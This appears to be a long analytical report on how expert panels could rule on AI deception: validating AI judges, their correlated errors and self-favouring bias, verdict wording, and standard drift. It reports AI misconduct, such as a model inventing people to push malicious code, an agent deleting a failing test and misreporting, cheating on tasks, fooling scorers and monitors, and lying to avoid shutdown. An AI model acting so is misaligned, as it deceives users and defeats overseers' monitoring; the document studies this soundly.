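Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The team tried the method on AI answers about the news.

| Standard | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI judge against the experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
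| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Political lean narrowly failed the first test. State control and neutrality passed, but their 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.52 and 0.60, so their true values may be below the threshold.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality, without showing them the experts' labels. The calibrated judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for one agent and 0.03 for the other. The comparison is a little unfair, because the calibrated judge had the experts' definition of a bad source and the agents had to guess it. But it still suggests that a panel can't just give a strong model the transcripts and ask which agents were deceptive.

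Even the calibrated judge did much worse on whole answers than on single sources. Its scores for an answer's overall sourcing correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.37. A panel should therefore validate the AI on the judgment it will make, since success on the component checks may not carry over.

A minimum F1 of 0.70 is also too lenient for a search. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and an AI judge finds 14 of them and wrongly flags six others. Its F1 is 0.70, but it has missed 30% of the deceptive transcripts. A panel should set a separate minimum for recall.

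Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have produced different labels, and they had a senior expert settle each disagreement. If experts hold two stable views of what deception requires, a panel could instead calibrate one AI judge to each view and report both counts.

### Failure on unfamiliar material

An AI judge can pass validation and then fail on new material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four AI judges designed to recognise harmful answers. The team used five attack methods to get harmful answers out of four models, and people labelled 6,642 of the results. Earlier validations of such judges had found high agreement with people, but on material less distorted by attacks.

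On a subset where half the answers were harmful, many of the judges' scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge's scores ranged from 45% for a small Llama model to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. On the Llama model's answers, another judge's probability of rating a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

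The four judges were weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the test was harder than ordinary use because another AI judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But a panel's cases are filtered in a similar way, because they usually reach the panel after a monitor has flagged them.

Agreement among the judges did not guarantee that they were right either. On several kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. At least three of the four judges were right 30% of the time or less on answers that the other three all got wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge would have done about as well on those answers as on the rest.

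False alarms can also change the result of a comparison. One attack tries many random variations of a request until a judge flags an answer. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once the team corrected for false alarms. A panel that uses AI to read thousands of transcripts will face the same problem, so a person should confirm any claim that at least one agent did a particular thing.

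### Nine judges worth about two

Adding more AI judges helps surprisingly little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on deciding how one sentence related to another, such as whether it followed or contradicted it. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. By the formula used earlier for human panels, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On this and two similar datasets, Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent judges. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people make more varied mistakes than models do.

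Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different developers as among three of Google's Gemini models.

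When the team added five weaker judges, all small open-weight models, to a group of six leading models, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved as a trio.

These results are a good reason not to give AI models seats on the panel. On a nine-member panel, three leading models would hold a third of the votes and often cast them the same way. A model that is right 92% of the time may deserve a vote more than a person who is right 70% of the time when the questions have known answers, but nobody has measured such an accuracy for rulings on intent. AI judges can settle the kinds of narrow factual questions that tests have shown they answer accurately, and people can vote on the rest.

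### Leniency towards relatives

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer, so they overrate models less accurate than themselves. In some cases, judges greatly overrated models from their own developer. Similarly, an AI reader that tends to assume its surroundings are simulated might find Mythos 5's reasons for attacking sensible.

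A judge model's leniency toward its own family is hard to measure, because it may favor that family's answers simply because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same model's answers. In all four model families they tested, answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the others. The order of the answers had an even larger effect. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons, so a panel should always run each comparison in both orders.

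Other studies disagree about how common it is for AI judges to be lenient toward models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own family most, though GPT-5 did so only weakly. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of this kind in ratings of child safety. A panel therefore can't assume that a judge will favour its own family, or know in advance how strongly.

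Hiding the author's name is probably not enough to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of this preference. The rest may come from familiar style or content. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models judged selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. The preference disappeared when the author was hidden, but labelling a selection as the judge's own still raised its score.

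In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, summarized in *Section 4b*, telling the model that Claude had written a transcript changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This suggests that such labels have little effect, but the model could still prefer Claude's way of reasoning in unlabeled transcripts.

The study closest to a panel's work is about models approving their own risky actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action either in a new conversation or as a follow-up just after the model had taken it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code in the follow-up. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was usually much weaker for actions by other models, so a developer that tests a monitor only on other models'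 actions may overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own.

Investigators can avoid most of this bias by copying the record into a new conversation. The bias is another reason to be cautious about stopping a recorded run and asking the agent whether its conduct was acceptable, because models were most lenient in that arrangement.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) showed that the reasoning under review can also sway AI judges, even when the actions stay the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead one of its monitors. A panel could give one AI reader the full record and another only the actions and their results, then have a person examine the cases where the two disagree.

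*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of an AI system that maintains documentation, offers a sensible way to choose the judges. Three models from three other developers decided by majority, while a model from the system's own developer judged the same items without affecting the result. That model wasn't consistently lenient, and it called 164 statements incorrect where the majority called 57 incorrect. This arrangement protects against judges favoring a system from their own developer but not against errors that all developers' models share, so people still have to check a sample.

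### How much people have to re-read

Suppose an AI reader misses a share p of deceptive transcripts. The probability that it catches all of n known deceptive transcripts, if they are independent, is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If the AI reader misses none of 300 known cases, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it misses one or two, the organisers need a larger test to support the same claim. They should set its size in advance so that they can't stop when the results happen to look good.

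| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Published validations are often much smaller. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched the human labels on all 24 notes the team checked. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

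The cases in the table have to be known positives. Re-reading transcripts that the AI cleared shows how many of them are deceptive, but the miss rate is the share of all deceptive transcripts that the AI cleared. Suppose the AI flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts, and people confirm that 80 of the 100 are deceptive. They then re-read a random 300 of the 1,200 cleared transcripts and find no deception. With 95% confidence, at most ten of the cleared transcripts are deceptive. Ten is about 1% of the cleared transcripts, but ten missed and 80 found would be a miss rate of 11%. If people had confirmed only five of the flagged transcripts, the AI could have missed two thirds of the deceptive ones.

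The organisers could create known positives by putting models trained to deceive through the same kind of exercise and mixing their transcripts in with the real ones. As with seed questions, these planted cases should vary, and some of the models should have nothing planted in them. The organisers should also check that the AI reader can't recognise the planted cases, which would let it read them more carefully. Even then, the 1% applies only to deception that resembles what they planted.

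People can't re-read 300 transcripts of a million words each, because that would take about ten working years. They could read 300 random passages of 5,000 words in about 100 hours, or 11 hours for each of nine judges. If they find nothing that the AI missed, fewer than 1% of all passages contain missed deception. In a record of 1,300 such transcripts, up to 2,600 passages could still contain it. Random re-reading can show that missed deception isn't common, but it can't rule out a single serious act. To rule that out, investigators need records that the agents couldn't alter, such as the logs of the systems they attacked, and should trace every serious effect in those logs back to the agent that caused it.

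## Wording the verdict: what scientific bodies and reviewers have learned

Most people who act on a panel's verdict will read only a sentence or two of it, so a badly chosen phrase can waste months of careful work. Bodies that rule on climate, cancer and medical treatment have spent decades learning how readers misunderstand their verdicts. The international panels on AI could draw on that experience more than they have so far.

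### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to use two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and authors normally state it only when the evidence is good enough to support a number.

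| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Low confidence that storms have become stronger" means that the records are too poor to tell, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that storms probably haven't become stronger. Confidence is different from probability, which is why people can be very confident that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads.

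Fixed terms make it easier to see when experts have changed their minds. In 2001 the IPCC said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it said human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the main cause.

Readers don't interpret terms like "very likely" as the IPCC defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. People gave answers much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table of definitions. A later study by Budescu's group found the same pattern in 24 countries. Printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. A panel on alignment should therefore always put the number next to the word.

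The panel would also have to adapt both scales. A probability suits a factual prediction, such as whether a model would repeat its conduct in new runs. But a 70% chance that a model is "deceptive" is ambiguous, because it could reflect doubt about what the model was doing or about what the word covers. The panel can give probabilities for the facts and report votes on the definition. When it rates agreement, it should assess whether the replays, the logs and the model's internal activity support the same conclusion, rather than whether the judges agree with each other.

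Government delegates go through the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on each sentence, while the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets a few governments remove whatever embarrasses them. In 2014 delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped write the report, complained that they had deleted about three quarters of the text on international cooperation. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

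An AI developer would have a much stronger interest in a verdict on its own model than most governments have in a climate summary, so the panel should not have to negotiate each sentence with the developer or get its consent to the wording.

### Strong evidence of a small risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 substances cause cancer, Group 2A substances probably do, and Group 2B substances possibly do. The groups don't measure how many cancers a substance causes.

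In October 2015 an IARC working group put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoke. Newspapers reported that bacon now ranked alongside smoking. By IARC's figures, eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. That would raise a lifetime risk of 5% to roughly 6%, whereas smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over. IARC published an explanation of the difference with its verdict, but the shared label was more memorable.

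Readers can misread a ruling on a model in the same way. Investigators might have conclusive evidence that one model deceived a user in one of 10,000 runs, and only suggestive evidence that another does so in one of every ten. A label based on the strength of the evidence would make the first model sound worse, although the second probably matters more to anyone deciding whether to release a model. The verdict has to state the rate and the harm in the same sentence as the finding, because readers will otherwise guess them.

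The World Health Organization handled this better with the sweetener aspartame in July 2023. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic, and on the same day a separate expert committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than nine to fourteen cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed that. Many headlines still led with cancer, but reporters could include the intake limit in their stories.

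### Outside jurors and a science court

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held more than a hundred conferences to reach verdicts on disputed medical questions. Each panel consisted of doctors, researchers and members of the public, none of whom had taken a public position on the topic. Specialists presented evidence for about a day and a half, and the panel then drafted its statement, often working through the night. On the third morning it read the draft aloud and listened to objections, and that afternoon it presented a final version to the press.

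The format kept advocates out of the jury, and the deadline guaranteed an answer. But the jurors were new to the subject and settled the exact wording while short of sleep. Under that kind of deadline, sentences tend to survive because nobody has the energy to oppose them. In 1987, Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues concluded from hospital records that the conferences had also mostly failed to change what doctors did.

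Outside jurors did not guarantee acceptance either. In January 1997 a panel found that the evidence did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, and two members attached a minority report. The director of the National Cancer Institute publicly disagreed, the Senate voted 98–0 for a resolution supporting screening, and within about two months the institute recommended screening for women in their forties. NIH eventually closed the programme because other organisations had taken over much of the work, using systematic reviews that took months.

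In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" that would rule only on facts and leave policy to elected politicians. In the version that a presidential advisory group developed in 1976, each side would have a case manager who published a list of factual statements, and the opposing manager would accept or challenge each one. The managers would then cross-examine each other on the challenged statements before scientists from neighbouring fields, who would publish their findings without recommending any action.

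Critics, including the physicist Barry Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, objected that facts can't be separated so neatly from values, and that officials could use a ruling on the facts to close a political dispute. In Minnesota, for example, farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line when the governor suggested a science court on its health effects in 1977. The farmers also wanted a hearing on whether the state needed the line and why it had to cross their land. The parties never agreed on terms, and the court never sat.

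The critics are right about a word like "deceptive", because no court of fact could decide whether a literally true but misleading report counts as deceptive. The exchange of statements would still be worth copying. In the case of the coding agent that deleted a failing test, both sides would accept the log, the deletion and the wording of the report. The hearing could then go straight to whether the agent's remark about what the user wanted shows intent.

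### Fifteen hours on the origin of COVID-19

In the winter of 2023–24, a private company called Rootclaim staged something like a science court. The company, founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates how likely disputed claims are to be true. It had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory, and it offered to bet $100,000 on this in a judged debate. Peter Miller, an amateur who had studied the question closely, accepted the bet and argued that the outbreak began naturally at a market in Wuhan.

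The two sides agreed on two judges: Will Van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. The judges heard about 15 hours of argument by video in three sessions and questioned the debaters. Each then published a long written decision. Both ruled for a natural origin, and Miller won the money.

Rootclaim did not accept that it was wrong. It argued that the judges had mishandled the probability calculations, and that long live sessions reward a debater with a good memory and quick answers, whose factual claims nobody can check on the spot. It wanted more of the debate to be in writing, and more chances to correct the judges' misunderstandings before they ruled.

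Rootclaim's complaint about live argument is fair, even though Rootclaim had issued the challenge, agreed to the judges and made the complaint after losing. A panel could address it by sending both sides a draft of its reasoning, without the conclusion, and giving them a week to point out errors of fact. The complaint about probabilities also has some merit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the best-known account of the debate, compared the odds that six people had assigned, including the debaters, the judges and himself. The estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude, or about seven without Miller's, the most extreme. People reached such numbers by multiplying many uncertain factors as if each were independent. An alignment panel would reach an equally meaningless certainty if it multiplied the evidence from a model's reasoning, its answers and its internal activity in the same way.

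The debate didn't settle the question for anybody else. In January 2025 the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Many headlines left out the confidence level and reported that the CIA now favoured a lab leak. They were strictly accurate, but readers couldn't tell from them how little evidence the assessment rested on.

### Two international panels on AI

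Governments now have two scientific bodies to consult on AI. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and picks the writers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair seeks consensus and then decides the final text. Advisers who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

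Unlike at the IPCC, no government can delete a sentence. Readers have to trust one person's judgment instead, although the rules require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree.

The United Nations General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity and had full control over the content of their first report, published in July 2026. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell how many members doubted a given sentence.

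The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissent and a rule letting an advisory council change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The notes would have helped. The two-thirds rule would have stopped a single government from blocking a sentence, but it would also have let a political majority rewrite a scientific finding.

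The two bodies' statements about alignment show how much the missing scales matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more commonly tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The UN panel writes that models "may understand when they are being tested". "Could" and "may" are compatible with almost any probability, so neither sentence would help anyone decide how far models' ability to recognize tests explains the better results of Mythos 5's successors.

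The UN panel is bolder on deception. It defines deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's "knowledge, plans or capabilities", and finds that observers increasingly see it in practice. It cites models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. The definition doesn't require intent, so it could cover trained reflexes that Smith and colleagues would exclude. Shutdown experiments are also disputed, since models in one of them stopped interfering once told that shutdown took priority. The panel gives this passage no confidence rating. It lists examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity, jobs and the environment, but neither deception nor interpretability is among them.

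The panel discusses interpretability only briefly. It considers interpretability methods increasingly important for finding hidden dangerous behaviour. It calls written reasoning promising if the reasoning is faithful and legible, and notes that outsiders need deeper access to check classifiers trained on a closed model's internal activity. This is reasonable, but a funder couldn't learn from it whether sparse autoencoders work. The panel did better on economics, where it presented forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude and explained that they rest on different assumptions. It could have described the dispute over deception in the same way.

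In September the panel published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation. It then raises the graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel says the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats that uncertainty as reassurance. This wording is more careful about the future than about the incident, because "goals of their own" is the contested part. The outside investigators had found agents working hard to fool an automated scorer, which fits an excessive attachment to the assigned task at least as well.

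Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also criticise the choice of case and the panel's opacity. The press release partly answers this criticism by putting the security failures first. But they are right that the framing of a question can decide who gets the blame. The answer to both "Was the model misaligned?" and "Did the company take reasonable care?" can be "yes", so a panel that rules on only one should say that it hasn't considered the other.

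The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. A government should not count their agreement as two independent opinions.

### METR grades Anthropic's case

The most carefully worded verdict on alignment so far came from a small team of reviewers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own initiative. Anthropic examined eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and argued that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

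METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades each claim separately on information (how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence), rigour (whether the reasoning supports the claim) and agreement (whether METR itself believes the claim, given all the evidence it knows of). These are the March grades for the overall conclusion and the four general claims behind it.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
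|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| Its training was unlikely to give it dangerous goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |
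| It can't reason secretly or plan well enough to do ambitious harm under existing safeguards | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |

METR graded the conclusion and the argument separately, so it could accept the conclusion and still tell Anthropic, and everyone else, where the argument was weak. With a single grade, it would have had to either endorse a weak argument or reject a conclusion it believed.

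The "uncertain" matters more than its place in the table suggests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and thought the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour. On one set of METR's own long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs. If the model could hide its goals, an assessment that found no dangerous goals is only weak evidence that it had none. Suppose the chance of dangerous goals was 10% before the assessment. If a model with such goals would pass the assessment 5% of the time, passing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would pass half the time, the chance is still about 5%.

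METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence against clumsy sabotage but weaker evidence against a saboteur that is patient. No such record exists on the day a model is released, so the same argument about a new model would deserve a lower grade.

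METR's grades for the conclusion and the reasoning are not fully separate, because it defines a "critical" issue as one severe enough to make it disagree with the report's key conclusion. A worthless argument for something that METR believed on other grounds could therefore get no worse than "significant". A panel should grade the reasoning as if it had no other information. "Very low" also has no number attached, so Anthropic and METR could agree on the phrase while one meant a chance of one in a thousand and the other meant one in a million.

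One of METR's smaller objections shows why wording matters. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff members believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question or, as METR points out, felt pressured. Readers can consider both explanations only if they see "5 of 16, then 0 of 16 after follow-up" rather than just "0 of 16".

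METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and dropped or softened some objections because of the answers. It labels the dropped objections "resolved by private correspondence". For example, METR wanted to know why the model refused to help with safety research less often than its predecessors. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause, which the public still doesn't know. In another case, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had checked those by hand. METR published these details, so readers can judge whether the hand check was enough. Anthropic also admitted that a test of covert sabotage had flaws, which had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR less worried about that result but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

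The label is much better than silently deleting the objection, but readers have to take the answer on trust when they most want reasons. Even when the answer has to stay secret, a panel could state what kind of answer it was, since an experiment the panel inspected should count for more than a staff member's explanation.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones, and changed its view of the claim about training from "mostly agree" to "agree". METR (2026) published both reviews with a list of what it had removed, and advises readers to use the February one, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good advice, because several of the objections disappeared as a result of Anthropic rewriting its argument, which was useful but added no new information about the model.

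### What a written verdict should contain

These cases suggest that a verdict should have five parts: the finding, the panel's confidence in it, the evidence the panel relied on, any dissent, and what would change the panel's mind. The table shows an example verdict on Mythos 5's treatment of the software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The votes and probabilities are invented.

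| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | In one of 122 runs, Mythos 5 invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code. He refused, and no harm is known. The panel calls this deception of the maintainer. It has not ruled on whether the model deceived its testers. |
| Confidence | That the model invented the people in order to influence him: extremely likely (95–99%), with high confidence. How often it would do this outside cybersecurity exercises: no estimate. |
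| Evidence | The log of the run and the project's public record. The panel gave replays less weight, because investigators had edited the model's summary of its past work. It used no private evidence. |
| Dissent | Two of nine judges accept the facts but would require similar attempts in several runs before using the word "deception". |
| What would change it | Proof that somebody else controlled the invented identities. For the two dissenters, the same conduct in new runs. |

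The finding includes the rate and the harm, so readers don't have to guess them from the strength of the label. It also includes the question the panel left open. The judges disagree only about the definition, which a general statement of "broad consensus" can't convey. All nine agree about what the model did, so a developer deciding how closely to monitor it can ignore the dissent.

Panels most often leave out the last part. METR came close to including it with its recommendations, which include measuring how often the model recognises tests and training a copy of the model to see how well it can hide its reasoning. A panel could go further and say which results would change its "uncertain" to "agree" or "disagree". If the judges can't think of any result that would change a finding, they have probably ruled on the meaning of a word, and they should say so.

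The panel should write the one-sentence version of its verdict itself, because journalists and press offices will otherwise do it. It can also test the sentence before publication, much as Budescu tested the IPCC's wording. The panel would show the draft to a few dozen people who resemble the intended readers and ask how likely the finding is to be true, how often the behaviour happens, and what they would do about it. If their answers differ widely from the judges', the panel should rewrite the sentence.

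## Keeping the standard the same from year to year

Each verdict describes one model or batch of models at one time. Anyone who wants to know whether alignment is improving therefore needs at least two verdicts, and the panel must have applied the same standard in both. Otherwise, it may report progress only because its judges have become more tolerant, or miss real progress because they have become more demanding. The judges may not notice the change, because a standard that shifts slowly usually feels the same to the person applying it.

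### Where drift comes from

Judges can become stricter or laxer while the rubric stays the same. A misleading progress report that shocked a judge in her first week may seem ordinary after 500 transcripts. A panel's standard also changes when lenient members replace strict ones.

The meaning of a word can also change as models improve. When a weak model wrongly reported that its code worked, most people assumed it had made a mistake. They would be quicker to suspect deliberate deception if a model that can plan for hours made the same false report.

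Finally, a panel can revise its rubric, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when they added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI. Even an announced revision, which isn't strictly drift, misleads anyone who compares only the headline figures. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), for example, the average company score fell by 17 points to 41. But Stanford had changed the indicators for the first time and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32, so the lower average doesn't show whether the other companies had become less open, or by how much.

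### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested how people apply a category when examples of it become rare. In the first of seven studies, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% for the last 650. The second group began to call some shades blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group judged each shade at the end much as it had at the start.

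The category still widened in a second study, in which the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common. In a third, with 91 students, they asked some to judge each shade the same way throughout, and gave others the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. On the study's statistical measure, the shift was about a quarter larger with the instruction alone than without it, and about 30% smaller with the bonus added.

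A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed the category instead.

The last study most closely resembled a panel's work. Acting as an ethics board, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and describe it as a remedy for itching.

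These results suggest that if models deceive people less often, a panel will start to call milder conduct deceptive, such as an overoptimistic progress report. It would then understate the improvement. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a panel that sees more deception every year may get used to it and understate how much worse the models have become.

Other research has found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot experiments with many studies of visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites evidence that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each judgment if they were right. Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more inclined to see a fracture when fractures were rare and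 experts were less inclined to, but the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* repeated the basic experiment with psychiatric symptoms and found that the category widened only slightly.

An alignment panel consists of experts who rarely learn whether they were right, so these findings support conflicting predictions about its standard. Its judges also have a written rubric and far more time than the half second each dot was shown. The organisers therefore shouldn't correct the panel's figures by an assumed amount. They can reduce the risk of a shifting standard by keeping the mix of cases constant, since the students who saw a constant mix kept a constant standard. If deception becomes rare, the organisers can give the judges clear examples of it from earlier years and exclude those examples from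 the new rate.

### What examiners and trial doctors do

Exam boards have to hold thousands of markers to one standard. When markers work on screen, some boards mix in scripts whose marks senior examiners have already agreed, and stop any marker whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. To compare marking across years, TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science in schools, has its current scorers re-mark a sample of answers from the previous round.

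Large clinical trials often have an endpoint committee, a group of doctors who decide whether each reported event counts as, say, a heart attack. They follow a written charter and don't know which treatment the patient received. The charter matters because medical definitions change. In 2000, cardiologists redefined heart attacks around troponin, a protein that shows up in the blood after even slight damage to the heart, and many patients who would previously have been diagnosed with angina were now diagnosed with a heart attack. A committee that switched definitions halfway through a trial would find more heart attacks even if the patients' health hadn't changed.

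The standards that members of an endpoint committee apply can still drift, but the members judge both treatment groups over the same period, so drift affects both about equally. A panel that compares this year's models with last year's lacks that protection unless it judges old and new cases together.

An alignment panel could therefore keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 anchor cases, each with its complete file, and mix them unmarked into the cases that judges read each year. The organisers should remove model names and dates, although judges may still recognise an old model by its style. The organisers should also keep the anchor cases secret, because a developer could otherwise train its models to avoid the specific conduct in those cases.

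Replacing no more than a third of the members each year keeps enough of the old panel for a comparison. New members should judge the anchor cases before they see any earlier rulings. Every version of the rubric should have a number and a date. When the wording changes, the panel should judge one batch of cases under both versions and publish both sets of results. When a newer model replaces an AI reader, the organisers should likewise run both models on the anchor cases while the old one is still available.

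The panel can also publish some decided cases, with reasons, as precedents. A rubric can't cover every case, and precedents let later judges compare a new omission, for example, with one already ruled deceptive. But precedents can preserve mistakes. A panel that had adopted Anthropic's July explanation of its cybersecurity incidents would have had to overrule itself in September. It should be free to do that, provided it says so and judges the affected cases again.

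### A fall from 30% to 20%

Suppose a panel reads a random sample of models' transcripts each year, along with the same 200 anchor cases.

| Share the panel calls deceptive | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New transcripts from that year | 30% | 20% |
| The same anchor cases | 40% | 30% |

The anchor cases haven't changed, so the ten-point fall in the second row must come from the panel, and the same change could explain much or all of the apparent improvement in the first row. If the panel's laxer standard also lowered the rate for the new transcripts by ten points, the year 1 standard would have given 20 + 10 = 30% in year 2, and the models haven't improved at all. If the panel instead flags three quarters as many transcripts of every kind as it did in year 1, the year 1 standard would have given 20 / 0.75 = 27%, an improvement of about three points.

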